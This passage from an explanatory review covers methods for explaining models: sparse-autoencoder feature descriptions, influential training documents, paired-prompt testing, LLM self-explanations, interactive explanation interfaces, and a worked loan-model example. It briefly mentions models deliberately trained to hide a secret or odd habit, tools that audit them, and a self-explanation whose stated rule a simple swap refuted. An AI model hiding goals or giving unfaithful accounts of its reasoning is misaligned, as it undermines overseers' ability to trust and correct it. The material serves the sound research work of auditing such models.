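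They then tested each description with a kind of forward simulation, in which a language model stands in for a person. In the *detection* test, the model uses the description to judge which texts activate the feature. In the *fuzzing* test, the model uses it to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing scores about 50% on either test.

The choice of texts can change the description completely, as two of their features show.

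| Texts shown | Description, shortened | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, strongest activations | Buffers that separate or protect things | 74% | 80% |
| Feature 1, whole range | Buffers and cushions, but also "buff" and "Buffy" | 93% | 95% |
| Feature 2, strongest activations | Food, often leftovers | 89% | 89% |
| Feature 2, whole range | Words near prepositions and articles | 54% | 57% |

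The strongest activations of the first feature all involved buffers, so a description based on them missed the weaker activations on enthusiasts and a television heroine. Sampling across the range of activations corrected the description. For the second feature, the wider sample was so mixed that the model writing the description missed the food. Sampling across the range produced better descriptions on average, but it can replace a description that is too narrow with one that is too vague.

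One compromise is to show both kinds of text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range. It also tests the descriptions on texts that activate a similar feature but not the one in question. These are harder cases because a description such as "food" may easily separate texts about leftovers from random text but fail to separate them from restaurant reviews.

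*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) suggests that someone who sees only a feature's strongest examples would hardly notice whether it is one of the most interpretable. The most interpretable features stayed easy to recognise from their strongest activations to their weakest, while accuracy on the others fell more sharply as activations weakened.

A feature with a high description score can also have the opposite failure and not activate on text that fits its description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on newly generated texts that should have activated them. Eight features with description scores above 0.9 did not activate on any of the new texts. For three of them, this may be because the generated texts began abruptly with the relevant words.

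### What people find when they check the descriptions

Kim and colleagues brought people back into the process by having three experts review the descriptions. Each expert spent about two hours with an interface that showed 20 texts per feature, five from each quarter of its range, next to three models' descriptions and their scores. The experts judged whether the descriptions fitted and, if not, whether the descriptions had missed a pattern or the feature had none.

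An estimated 45% to 51% of the 16,384 features were well explained, but these percentages are very rough. Each expert gave a final label to only about 100 features by hand, and a simple classifier extended those judgements to the rest. On a reference set, the experts' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, while the classifier's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

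Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with the automatic scores. Of the features without a coherent pattern, this rule counted 58% as well explained. But it accepted any average score above 0.35, which is lower than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a stricter threshold might have rejected more of them. The labels treated as correct came from one of the researchers, who consulted a language model's labels and reasons.

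A list of texts that activate a feature can't show which texts are missing from it, however many are sampled. In one case, a feature activated on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and a second feature activated on "state". Each looked sensible alone. It became clear only when an expert read the two lists side by side that the first feature, for no apparent reason, did not activate on "state".

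### Training documents behind an answer

Examples can also be the training documents that most influenced an answer. In Schoenegger and Roth's experiment, the ten most influential texts made a worse explanation than ten random ones, which suggests caution about showing such a list directly.

Karvonen and colleagues discuss two cases that suggest when single documents would help. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the replies in the original language. Each document might look like a stray error, so a user would need to see several to recognise the cause. In the other, a model kept giving a wrong answer that contradicted its own working, because it had memorised the problem with an incorrect solution. One document would be enough to show the cause in that case.

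Researchers had traced both causes with a tool that describes the network's activity in words. Karvonen and colleagues then gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for possible causes. One model included the translated prompts in its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and the other did so in 6 of 10. Both models included the memorised solution in their first three guesses in all 10 attempts. If causes like these are easy to guess, training documents may be most useful for checking a guess.

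### Paired prompts

A contrast for a language model is a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. Karvonen and colleagues automated the search for informative pairs with a system called CHIVE. The system uses Claude Opus 4.6 to look through another model's answers for unexpected behaviour, generate possible causes, edit the prompt to test each one, and compare how often the behaviour occurs before and after the edit.

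In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down and adds its second parameter, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. The parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, typically as 2 to 9. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", it misstated the range in 1 of 30.

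That pair alone leaves open whether the meaning of the names mattered or any renaming would have prevented the error. Further pairs showed that the meaning mattered, because the error also occurred with "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, but not with "multiplier" and "offset".

In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. Few people would have thought to list that phrase as a feature beforehand.

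Finding a small edit that changes an output is harder in text than in a table, because words can't change by small amounts. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model propose an edit and check whether it works. If it doesn't, the model tries again with feedback, such as a list of the most salient words. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the edits and several kinds of feedback combined, the method changed the predicted topic of 97.5% of news articles, compared with 42% to 64% for three earlier methods.

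However, the edits were large. The edited texts had a similarity to the originals of 0.46, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.7 for two of the earlier methods. A reader who sees half an article rewritten learns little about which words mattered. The models being explained were also BERT-type classifiers with a few fixed labels, so the results may not carry over to open-ended answers.

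### How many pairs a general claim needs

The randomNum test can show how much one contrast can establish. Suppose the names made no difference and Gemma got the range wrong half the time. A tester who ran each version once would still see an error with the old names and none with the new ones 25% of the time. With thirty runs of each version, the fall from 26 errors to 1 is far too large to be luck.

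However, all 60 runs use the same script. They show that renaming the parameters corrects this answer, but more runs of that script wouldn't show that renaming corrects Gemma's answers about other scripts. To support the general claim that misleading parameter names cause Gemma's errors, the tester needs different scripts, drawn at random from those with misleading names that Gemma gets wrong.

Suppose renaming greatly reduces the errors in a share *p* of all such scripts. The chance that *n* random scripts all show the reduction is *pⁿ*. If they all do, the tester can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.05^(1/*n*), the value at which *pⁿ* equals 0.05.

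| Scripts tested, all showing the reduction | Lowest share of scripts still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Five pairs are therefore enough to claim that renaming helps with most scripts, and 29 are enough to claim that it helps with nine in ten. If one pair is an exception, the second claim needs 46 pairs. At 60 runs per pair, 29 pairs produce 1,740 answers, so in practice another language model has to grade them.

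The calculation fails if the tester picks scripts because renaming is known to work on them. It also fails if many of the scripts are near-copies, which together count as little more than one script. Collections of real prompts contain many near-copies, so Karvonen and colleagues kept at most five prompts that began with the same 100 characters. Even 59 perfect pairs would give no evidence about scripts unlike those in the collection, or about another model.

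### Two models given the same prompts

The other kind of contrast keeps the prompts fixed and varies the model, for example to find out what an update changed. It resembles the DISAGREEMENTS summaries for game-playing agents, except that a tester has to run each prompt many times to tell a real difference from random variation.

The comparison can also use the models' internal features. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) takes models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave oddly and compares each with its original. It takes each feature's highest activation in a prompt, averages this over many prompts, and ranks the features by how much the extra training raised that average. How clearly the odd behaviour shows up depends strongly on how the researchers trained it in, so success on one such model is weak evidence that the comparison would reveal a change in another.

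A comparison of two models leaves out whatever they share. If the old and new versions both misread randomNum, neither the answers nor the features would show the problem. The comparison suits someone who already understands the old model and wants to know what has changed.

### Attribution to tokens and internal features

Token attribution works much like occlusion, but two choices matter more than they did with a table. Someone has to decide how to measure the difference between two answers and whether to remove words, sentences or paragraphs. Removing one word often leaves a sentence understandable, so every word in a crucial sentence may get a low score.

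An internal feature can be strongly active while a model writes its answer without affecting the answer, so it's easy to mistake activation for attribution. To test whether a feature has an effect, researchers set it to zero and measure how much worse the model does, or strengthen it and see what the model writes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the first method to find the most important features.

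Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description. Features whose activating texts were harder to describe tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. A list of activating texts can therefore leave out the most useful thing about a feature.

### How well explanations help people predict answers

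Users can also ask a language model to explain itself, and the answer can look like a complete account of its reasons. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested such explanations on people. They used GPT-4 and yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

The 28 participants saw a question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of it. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

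The paper concludes that explanations help users, but the two-point gain is small enough to be chance, and some of it could come from seeing each question twice. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss and more worrying. Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. But an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs misled one participant into inferring that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

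Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The judges' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The judges probably gained so much partly because they could decline to guess, while people had to guess every time. On one set of questions, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without explanations, which is below chance and suggests that refusals counted as errors. If so, an explanation that merely led it to guess would have raised its score. Whatever the reason, a study that used only the judges would have overstated the benefit to people many times over.

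### When other models make the predictions

Most larger tests nevertheless use models as predictors. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the self-explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of inputs. The tasks included predicting heart disease, income and whether employees would leave. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second input in a pair, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its first answer.

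Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Mayne and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the most that was possible,

gain = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

where *a*₀ is the accuracy without explanations and *a*₁ the accuracy with them. A rise from 70% to 80%, for instance, is a third of the possible improvement. By this measure the gains ran from 11% to 37%.

These inputs were table rows written out as prose, and the two inputs in a pair differed in at most two features. This makes the pairs realistic and easy to build, but it also means the inputs have a list of features, which ordinary prompts lack. The results may therefore apply more to models used as loan classifiers than to open-ended writing. Each model also answered each input only once, so random variation could be mistaken for a false explanation.

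For 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so a single contrast refuted the general rule in its explanation.

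A model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no such knowledge when they trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would affect themselves and each other. Each model predicted the effects on itself only as well as the other model did. The two studies tested different models and skills, so both findings could be true.

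### Attributions in words against the model's own reasons

Hong and Roth later compared saliency with self-explanation directly, in the experiment where fluent paraphrases were of little use. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, used as the judge in place of people, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the rise in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, when the judge also saw an explanation of the first answer.

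| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Both sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's reasons, given after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A stock phrase quoting one sentence helped more than the reasons the models gave after answering, but less than the reasoning they wrote before answering. Isolated words did not help, and adding them to the sentence reduced its benefit. Quoting a second and third sentence raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, also predicted Llama's answers best when given step-by-step reasoning.

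The high scores for step-by-step reasoning don't necessarily mean that the judge came to understand the models. Seeing Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help the judge predict any competent model's answers.

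The reasoning may also have sometimes given the answer away. In one example, the new question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning the judge saw begins with a statement that the passage doesn't mention that office. Such a statement would be unlikely to appear in reasoning about a different question.

The pairs also differ from the other contrasts in this section because the second question is new rather than a small edit of the first. The test therefore can't show whether an explanation helps locate the point where an answer changes.

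### Whether internal features help with prediction

Karvonen and colleagues used the pairs from CHIVE to test explanations based on a model's internal activity. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation with Gemma-3-27B and judged 1,294 claims, each stating that an edit to the prompt would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The predictor had either the conversation alone or one of three tools as well. One tool listed the 15 most active features at chosen tokens, with their automated descriptions. Another described the activity in words, and the third answered questions about it.

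None of the tools helped the predictor rate true claims above false ones more reliably. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tools changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across different numbers of tool calls and tokens, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better as predictors.

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. Of the true claims made by the tool that described activity in words, only 0.6% stated that one caused the other. For the randomNum script, such a tool might report that the model was representing parameter names and a numerical range, which the predictor could already guess from the script.

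The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a secret or an odd habit. Those models often represent something that appears nowhere in the conversation, and an unexpected feature reveals it. The cause of an ordinary mistake is visible in the prompt, but so are many other things that could have caused it. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor edit the prompt, because that would have meant running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Outside such a test, anyone who can run the model can make the edit and count the answers.

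## Interface features for comparing and combining explanations

Running a model on an edited input is the most direct way to check an explanation, but it often required writing a one-off program, which was slow and shut out non-programmers. *The What-If Tool*, the 2018 Google Research post that launched the tool of that name, gives this as a reason for building it. The tool lets users edit a case on screen and see how the prediction changes.

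The tool comes from Google's People + AI Research initiative (PAIR). *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney et al., 2020) describes another PAIR tool, which runs in a web browser and combines explanations of single outputs, analysis of many cases and generated counterfactuals. This second tool is now called the *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* and handles images and tables as well as text.

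LIT seems to be better maintained than the What-If Tool. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a change to LIT's code in May 2025 and one to the What-If Tool's code in September 2024. RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* page dates the What-If Tool's latest release to October 2021. As of May 2025, PAIR had archived neither project.

Two other tools began as research prototypes. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built *Gamut* to study how data scientists understand models, and Microsoft offers it for download. Chromik and colleagues built SHAPTable, a spreadsheet of loan requests, for their 2021 experiment, in which participants overestimated how much they had learned.

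### Finding cases worth comparing

Gamut links views of feature importance, each feature's contribution across the data, and explanations of single cases. Selecting a case in one view highlights it in the others, so the user can see whether it is typical. In the loan table, selecting the three defaulters would show that two owe 10 and only F owes more. The user would then see that the table contains little evidence about debt among defaulters.

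Gamut was designed for generalized additive models, which compute each feature's contribution separately and then add the contributions together. Its charts would be less well suited to the loan model, because the contribution of debt also depends on the applicant's record.

Sorting brings similar cases together, so that the user doesn't blame one feature for a difference that another caused. SHAPTable lets users sort by any column. Sorting the loan table by debt would put the four applicants who owe 10 next to each other. Of these, B earns 15 more than D but scores 5 lower, so something other than income and debt must matter.

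Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), presents a filter that removes near-duplicates from long lists of counterfactuals. The filter groups counterfactuals by which features they change and keeps the one closest to the original in each group. This stops users from thinking that a feature is important just because it appears many times.

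But the filter can also remove useful evidence. B could reach the boundary by earning 54 and owing 8, or by earning 57 and owing 9. Comparing these two counterfactuals shows that each extra unit of debt requires three more units of income to offset it. Both change the same two features, though, so the filter would keep only one.

When an interface shows cases side by side, it can mark the features that differ. Bove's interface crosses out the old value and prints the new one in green. The interface in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) replaces every unchanged value with a dash. Such marks make it easier to see that a pair such as A and B differs in more than one way.

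Viewing a second sample helps users avoid basing a theory on one unusual set of cases. If one applicant in ten had defaulted, the chance of seeing no defaulters would fall from 19% with one random sample of 16 to 3% with two.

SHAPTable's samples are only partly random, because each contains four requests for every combination of predicted and actual outcome. The model is therefore wrong on half of the requests in a sample, although it was right on 83% of its validation data. This ensures that users see difficult cases but makes those cases look more common than they are.

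### Changing an input

The What-If Tool lets users edit cases by hand or with a program and rerun the model on them, according to ADR Association's *What-If Tool* page. SHAPTable similarly lets users enter an imaginary loan request. Editing helps users avoid mistaking a saliency score for the effect of changing a feature. That mistake is easy to make with B's debt, which has a Shapley value of 0 when A is the baseline.

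Bove's interface for car insurance makes many such edits automatically. It computes the price at up to 20 values of each numerical feature, keeping everything else fixed, and draws the results as bars. For B, such a chart would show the score falling by three points per unit of debt. The user would have to clear B's record and draw the chart again to see that the score can also fall by one point per unit.

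A slider can move a case gradually towards its counterfactual while the program recomputes the output at each step. As B's debt falls from 10 to 6 in steps of 1, the score rises from −10 through −7, −4 and −1 to 2. The user sees how much each step changes the score and where the decision changes, instead of assuming that only the full reduction would work. A slider can't show gradual change in a feature with no intermediate values, such as a past default, and one that moves several features at once hides which of them matters.

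In the 2023 Pacman study, every group that saw counterfactuals had a slider, so the results don't show whether the slider was better than two still pictures.

### Making saliency displays comparable

Saliency scores from different displays can be compared only if they use the same baseline. SHAPTable measures every score from 32%, the default rate in the loan data. If an interface instead used a different baseline for each applicant, B's debt could get a score of −10 in one display and 0 in another, and a user might think the model had changed how it treats debt.

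The colours need a common scale too. With all six loan applicants as the baseline, B's largest score is −9.2 and F's is −21.7. If each display used the darkest red for its own largest score, the two would look equally strong. SHAPTable also leaves a cell uncoloured if the feature's effect is below one percentage point. This reduces clutter, but users may conclude that the model ignores the feature.

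Users also need to know whether an explanation applies to other cases. *Making SHAP Rap* (Chromik, 2021) presents SHAPRap, which shows the scores for single loan requests beside box plots of the scores for the same feature values across the data. The box covers the middle half of the scores. An orange circle marks any score more than one and a half box-widths outside the box, to warn users not to generalise from it.

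For the loan model's debt gradients, this rule would work best when defaulters are rare. If they made up 10% of applicants, the box would shrink to a line at −1, and every defaulter's gradient of −3 would trigger a warning. At 30%, the box would stretch from −3 to −1, and nobody would get a warning.

The circles show that a score is unusual, but not how many cases an explanation covers. To show coverage, the program would have to check the explanation against every case. A mark beside B's gradient could then read "debt counts three times for 3 of 6 applicants".

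In a trial of SHAPRap with 16 people, six did worse than random guessing when they predicted the risk for six new requests, even with the box plots in view. Only six of the 16 already knew how to read a box plot. The trial had no comparison group, and Chromik chose requests with at most two unusual scores, so the test provides little evidence about the orange circles.

### The self-explanation scorecard

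Designers also have to decide which information to offer. The self-explanation scorecard, which Mueller and colleagues take from a 2019 report by Klein and others, ranks explanations by the complexity of the reasoning they support. It is based on the idea that people work out their own explanations from whatever material they get.

| Level | What the system provides | Example from the loan model |
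|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation | "Rejected" |
| 2. Features | Heat maps or highlighted features | B's debt has a gradient of −3 |
| 3. Successes | Cases the AI handled well | An approved applicant who repaid |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how the AI works | "The model scores income, debt and past defaults" |
| 5. AI reasoning | Decision rules or the weights given to information | The scoring formula |
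| 6. Failures | Mistakes | A rejected applicant who would have repaid |
| 7. Comparisons | Similar cases, counterfactuals, or weights under different conditions | B beside the same applicant with a clear record |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Reasons for mistakes, or controls that let users produce them | "The model rejected this applicant because it tripled the debt" |

Mueller and colleagues suppose that higher levels are generally more useful, but don't claim that they always are. The loan model is a counterexample, because the formula at level 5 shows the tripled weight directly, while a single failure at level 6 may reveal nothing about it.

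The level of an explanation also depends on the layout, so an interface can raise it without using a new explanation mode. B's gradient shown alone is at level 2. Showing it next to D's gradient of −1 compares weights under different conditions, which is level 7.

### Published design principles

Mueller and colleagues also list principles for designers, one of which is to write down what users should learn and then find the contrasts that would teach it. For the loan model, a designer might want users to learn how a default changes the effect of debt, and would show them the same cut in debt with and without a default. This works only if the designer already suspects that the two features interact.

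Another principle is to explain only when something surprises the user, because people don't always need an explanation. This would save reading time, but it could leave users mistaken about the model's global behaviour. Someone who believes in the flat 20-point charge will not be surprised when the model rejects B, so the interface would not correct them. An interface meant to teach global behaviour should also show cases the user hasn't asked about.

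Kölmel and colleagues cite 2015 principles from Kulesza and others that call for explanations to be accurate and complete without being overwhelming. Completeness conflicts with the aim of not overwhelming the user, so SHAPRap compromises by hiding its written explanations until the user points at part of the display.

### Whether more control helps people learn

Interactive displays often contain more information than the static ones they are compared with, so a better result may come from the extra information rather than the interaction. Kölmel and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They asked 64 students with technical majors to study a random forest for 30 minutes. Only three of its five features affected the output, and all five had letters instead of names so that students could not rely on general knowledge.

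All participants could open the same ten cases and request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. The settings for generating counterfactuals stayed fixed for one group, while the program changed them at random before each request for a second group. The third group used sliders to choose how readily each feature should change, and could exclude features.

Afterwards, participants named the features that mattered, predicted outputs for new cases and chose changes that would reverse an output.

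| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets requested | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Tested understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People who controlled the settings explored about twice as much as the fixed group but scored no higher on the test. They were also more frustrated and felt they understood less. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group had an illusion of explanatory depth. But that group did at least as well on the test as the others, so the other two groups may have underestimated their own understanding.

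The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit. With about 21 people per group, it would probably have missed a difference of less than about 1.3 points out of ten. The paper also describes the sliders inconsistently, stating in one place that a higher setting makes a feature less likely to change and implying the opposite in another. If the participants' instructions were equally unclear, that may explain some of their frustration.

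The information wasn't perfectly equal either, because everyone could request unlimited counterfactuals but the fixed settings always favoured the same kind. The sliders controlled the search for counterfactuals rather than the case itself, so the result may not apply to interfaces where users edit an input and see the new output.

### Tests of enhanced displays

Bove's first experiment tested two additions to SHAP scores for the price of car insurance. One was background information on how the AI sets prices and why insurers consider each feature, with a note that gender has no effect. The other was exploration, which included sorting and the charts of prices at other values. Eighty people answered 22 questions about one imaginary customer's price while viewing the interface.

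| Display | Correct answers, out of 22 | Satisfaction, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With background information | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

According to the thesis's abstract, both additions improve "intelligibility", but only satisfaction rose significantly. Background information's effect on understanding narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06), and exploration made no difference. Exploration may not have helped because people could often answer the questions, such as whether a feature affected the price or raised it, from the scores alone.

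An earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2019) had the opposite result, with interaction improving understanding but not satisfaction. Bove suggests that people expect so little openness from insurers that any explanation pleases them. Kölmel and colleagues note that such studies often gave the interactive group more information, which could account for the gain in understanding that Cheng found.

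In Bove's second experiment, each of 109 people saw either one counterfactual for a rejected loan application, 23 counterfactuals, or 23 with tools for comparing them. The tools marked changed values, rated how feasible each change was and filtered the list. On seven questions that everyone could answer, the three groups' average scores were 4.16, 5.14 and 5.00, respectively. Both groups that saw 23 counterfactuals did significantly better than the group that saw one.

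The comparison tools did not measurably improve understanding. On a 14-question test, people with the tools averaged 9.66 and people without them averaged 9.78. In written answers, ten people with the tools could pick out the most feasible changes, compared with four people without them. That ability is useful for advice, but it doesn't show that they knew more about the model.

Showing people many counterfactuals also caused a new misunderstanding. Fifteen people across the two groups thought they could combine changes from different examples. Earning 10 more and owing 3.33 less would get B approved, but either change alone is enough. In a model whose features interact differently, two changes that work separately might fail together.

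### Choosing an explanation to fit the question

An interface could also choose the display for users. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this in three steps. A language model first turns the user's question into a logical form and labels it with one of five explanation types. The system then looks up which method produces that type and runs it. Finally, a language model writes up the result.

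Questions about similar past cases lead to representative examples, and "what if" questions lead to counterfactuals. Questions about why the model gave one output instead of another lead to SHAP scores, which Chari and colleagues call contrastive. The other two types of explanation describe the data or give rules.

The system was tested on a model that predicts diabetes. The first step produced the logical form with an F1 score of 59%, a measure that counts both wrong and missing parts. Any mistake here can make the system answer the wrong question. In the last step, the written explanations scored only 25% for faithfulness to the results they were supposed to summarise. The abstract leaves this out and reports 70% faithfulness, which applies to the SHAP scores.

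In one example, the query was about a 55-year-old man with a body mass index of 18. The data covered only women, so no case could match. The system reported that it found no full match, but then summarised a group with an average age of 68 and body mass index of 29.

Twenty students and researchers who work with AI rated the explanations. Only a third were neutral or positive about being confident in the system, while 93% were neutral or positive about wanting to know more about what the AI had done. Chari and colleagues treat this curiosity as a good sign, but it could also mean that the explanations left out what people wanted to know. The study didn't test whether choosing the type of explanation automatically works better than always showing the same type.

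Even a perfect system of this kind depends on what the user asks. A user who asks "Why did the model reject B and approve A?" would get SHAP scores, which are consistent with the flat charge when A is the baseline. Asking "What if B owed 6?" would expose the mistake, but a user who believes in the flat charge has no particular reason to ask that.

### A session with the loan model

*What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes how data scientists form mental models of an AI system. According to Kölmel and colleagues' summary, data scientists repeatedly find new cases, revise their hypotheses and update their mental models. A loan officer could discover the tripled weight in the same way.

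The officer starts with the six applicants and their scores, sorted by record. Among those with a clear record, A and D have the same debt, but A earns 25 more and scores 25 higher. C earns 5 more than D, owes 5 less and scores 10 higher. Each unit of income therefore seems to add one point and each unit of debt to subtract one, so their score is income minus debt minus 30.

The same formula gives defaulters B, E and F scores of 10, 50 and −20. Their real scores are 20, 20 and 40 points lower. A flat 20-point penalty would explain B and E, but not F. F has both the lowest income and the largest debt, so the officer can't tell which one accounts for the extra 20 points.

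The officer then opens the Shapley values for the three defaulters, all with A as the baseline.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Past default |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −10 | 0 | −20 |
| E | 30 | 0 | −20 |
| F | −30 | −20 | −30 |

F earns 30 less than A and gets −30 for income, so income doesn't seem to be the problem. But F owes only 10 more than A and gets −20 for debt, and the default counts against F more than it does against the others. Debt and default seem to interact, though the scores don't show how.

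To find out, the officer edits F's debt and record while keeping the income at 30.

| Debt | Score with the default | Score with a clear record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −60 | −20 |
| 10 | −30 | −10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit of debt subtracts three points with the default and one point without it. When there is no debt, the default subtracts nothing, so it has no separate penalty.

This could still be a special rule for people with low incomes. The officer therefore writes down a prediction and then raises E's debt from 10 to 20. If debt counts three times, the score should be 90 − 60 − 30 = 0, whereas the flat deduction would give 20. The model returns 0, which matches debt counting three times.

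Finally, the officer draws new applicants, with extra defaulters, and predicts their scores before revealing the model's.

| New applicant | Income | Debt | Past default | Tripled debt predicts | Flat charge predicts | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 70 | 15 | yes | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| H | 55 | 20 | no | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| I | 100 | 25 | yes | −5 | 25 | −5 |
| J | 45 | 5 | yes | 0 | −10 | 0 |
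| K | 65 | 40 | no | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The tripled weight gives all five scores correctly. The flat charge gets the decision wrong for G, I and J, approving two applicants whom the model rejects and rejecting one whom it approves. H and K don't help distinguish the two rules because neither has defaulted, which is why the officer asked for extra defaulters. None of the defaulters so far owes more than 25, so the officer would need to enter one with a much larger debt to test whether the rule still holds.
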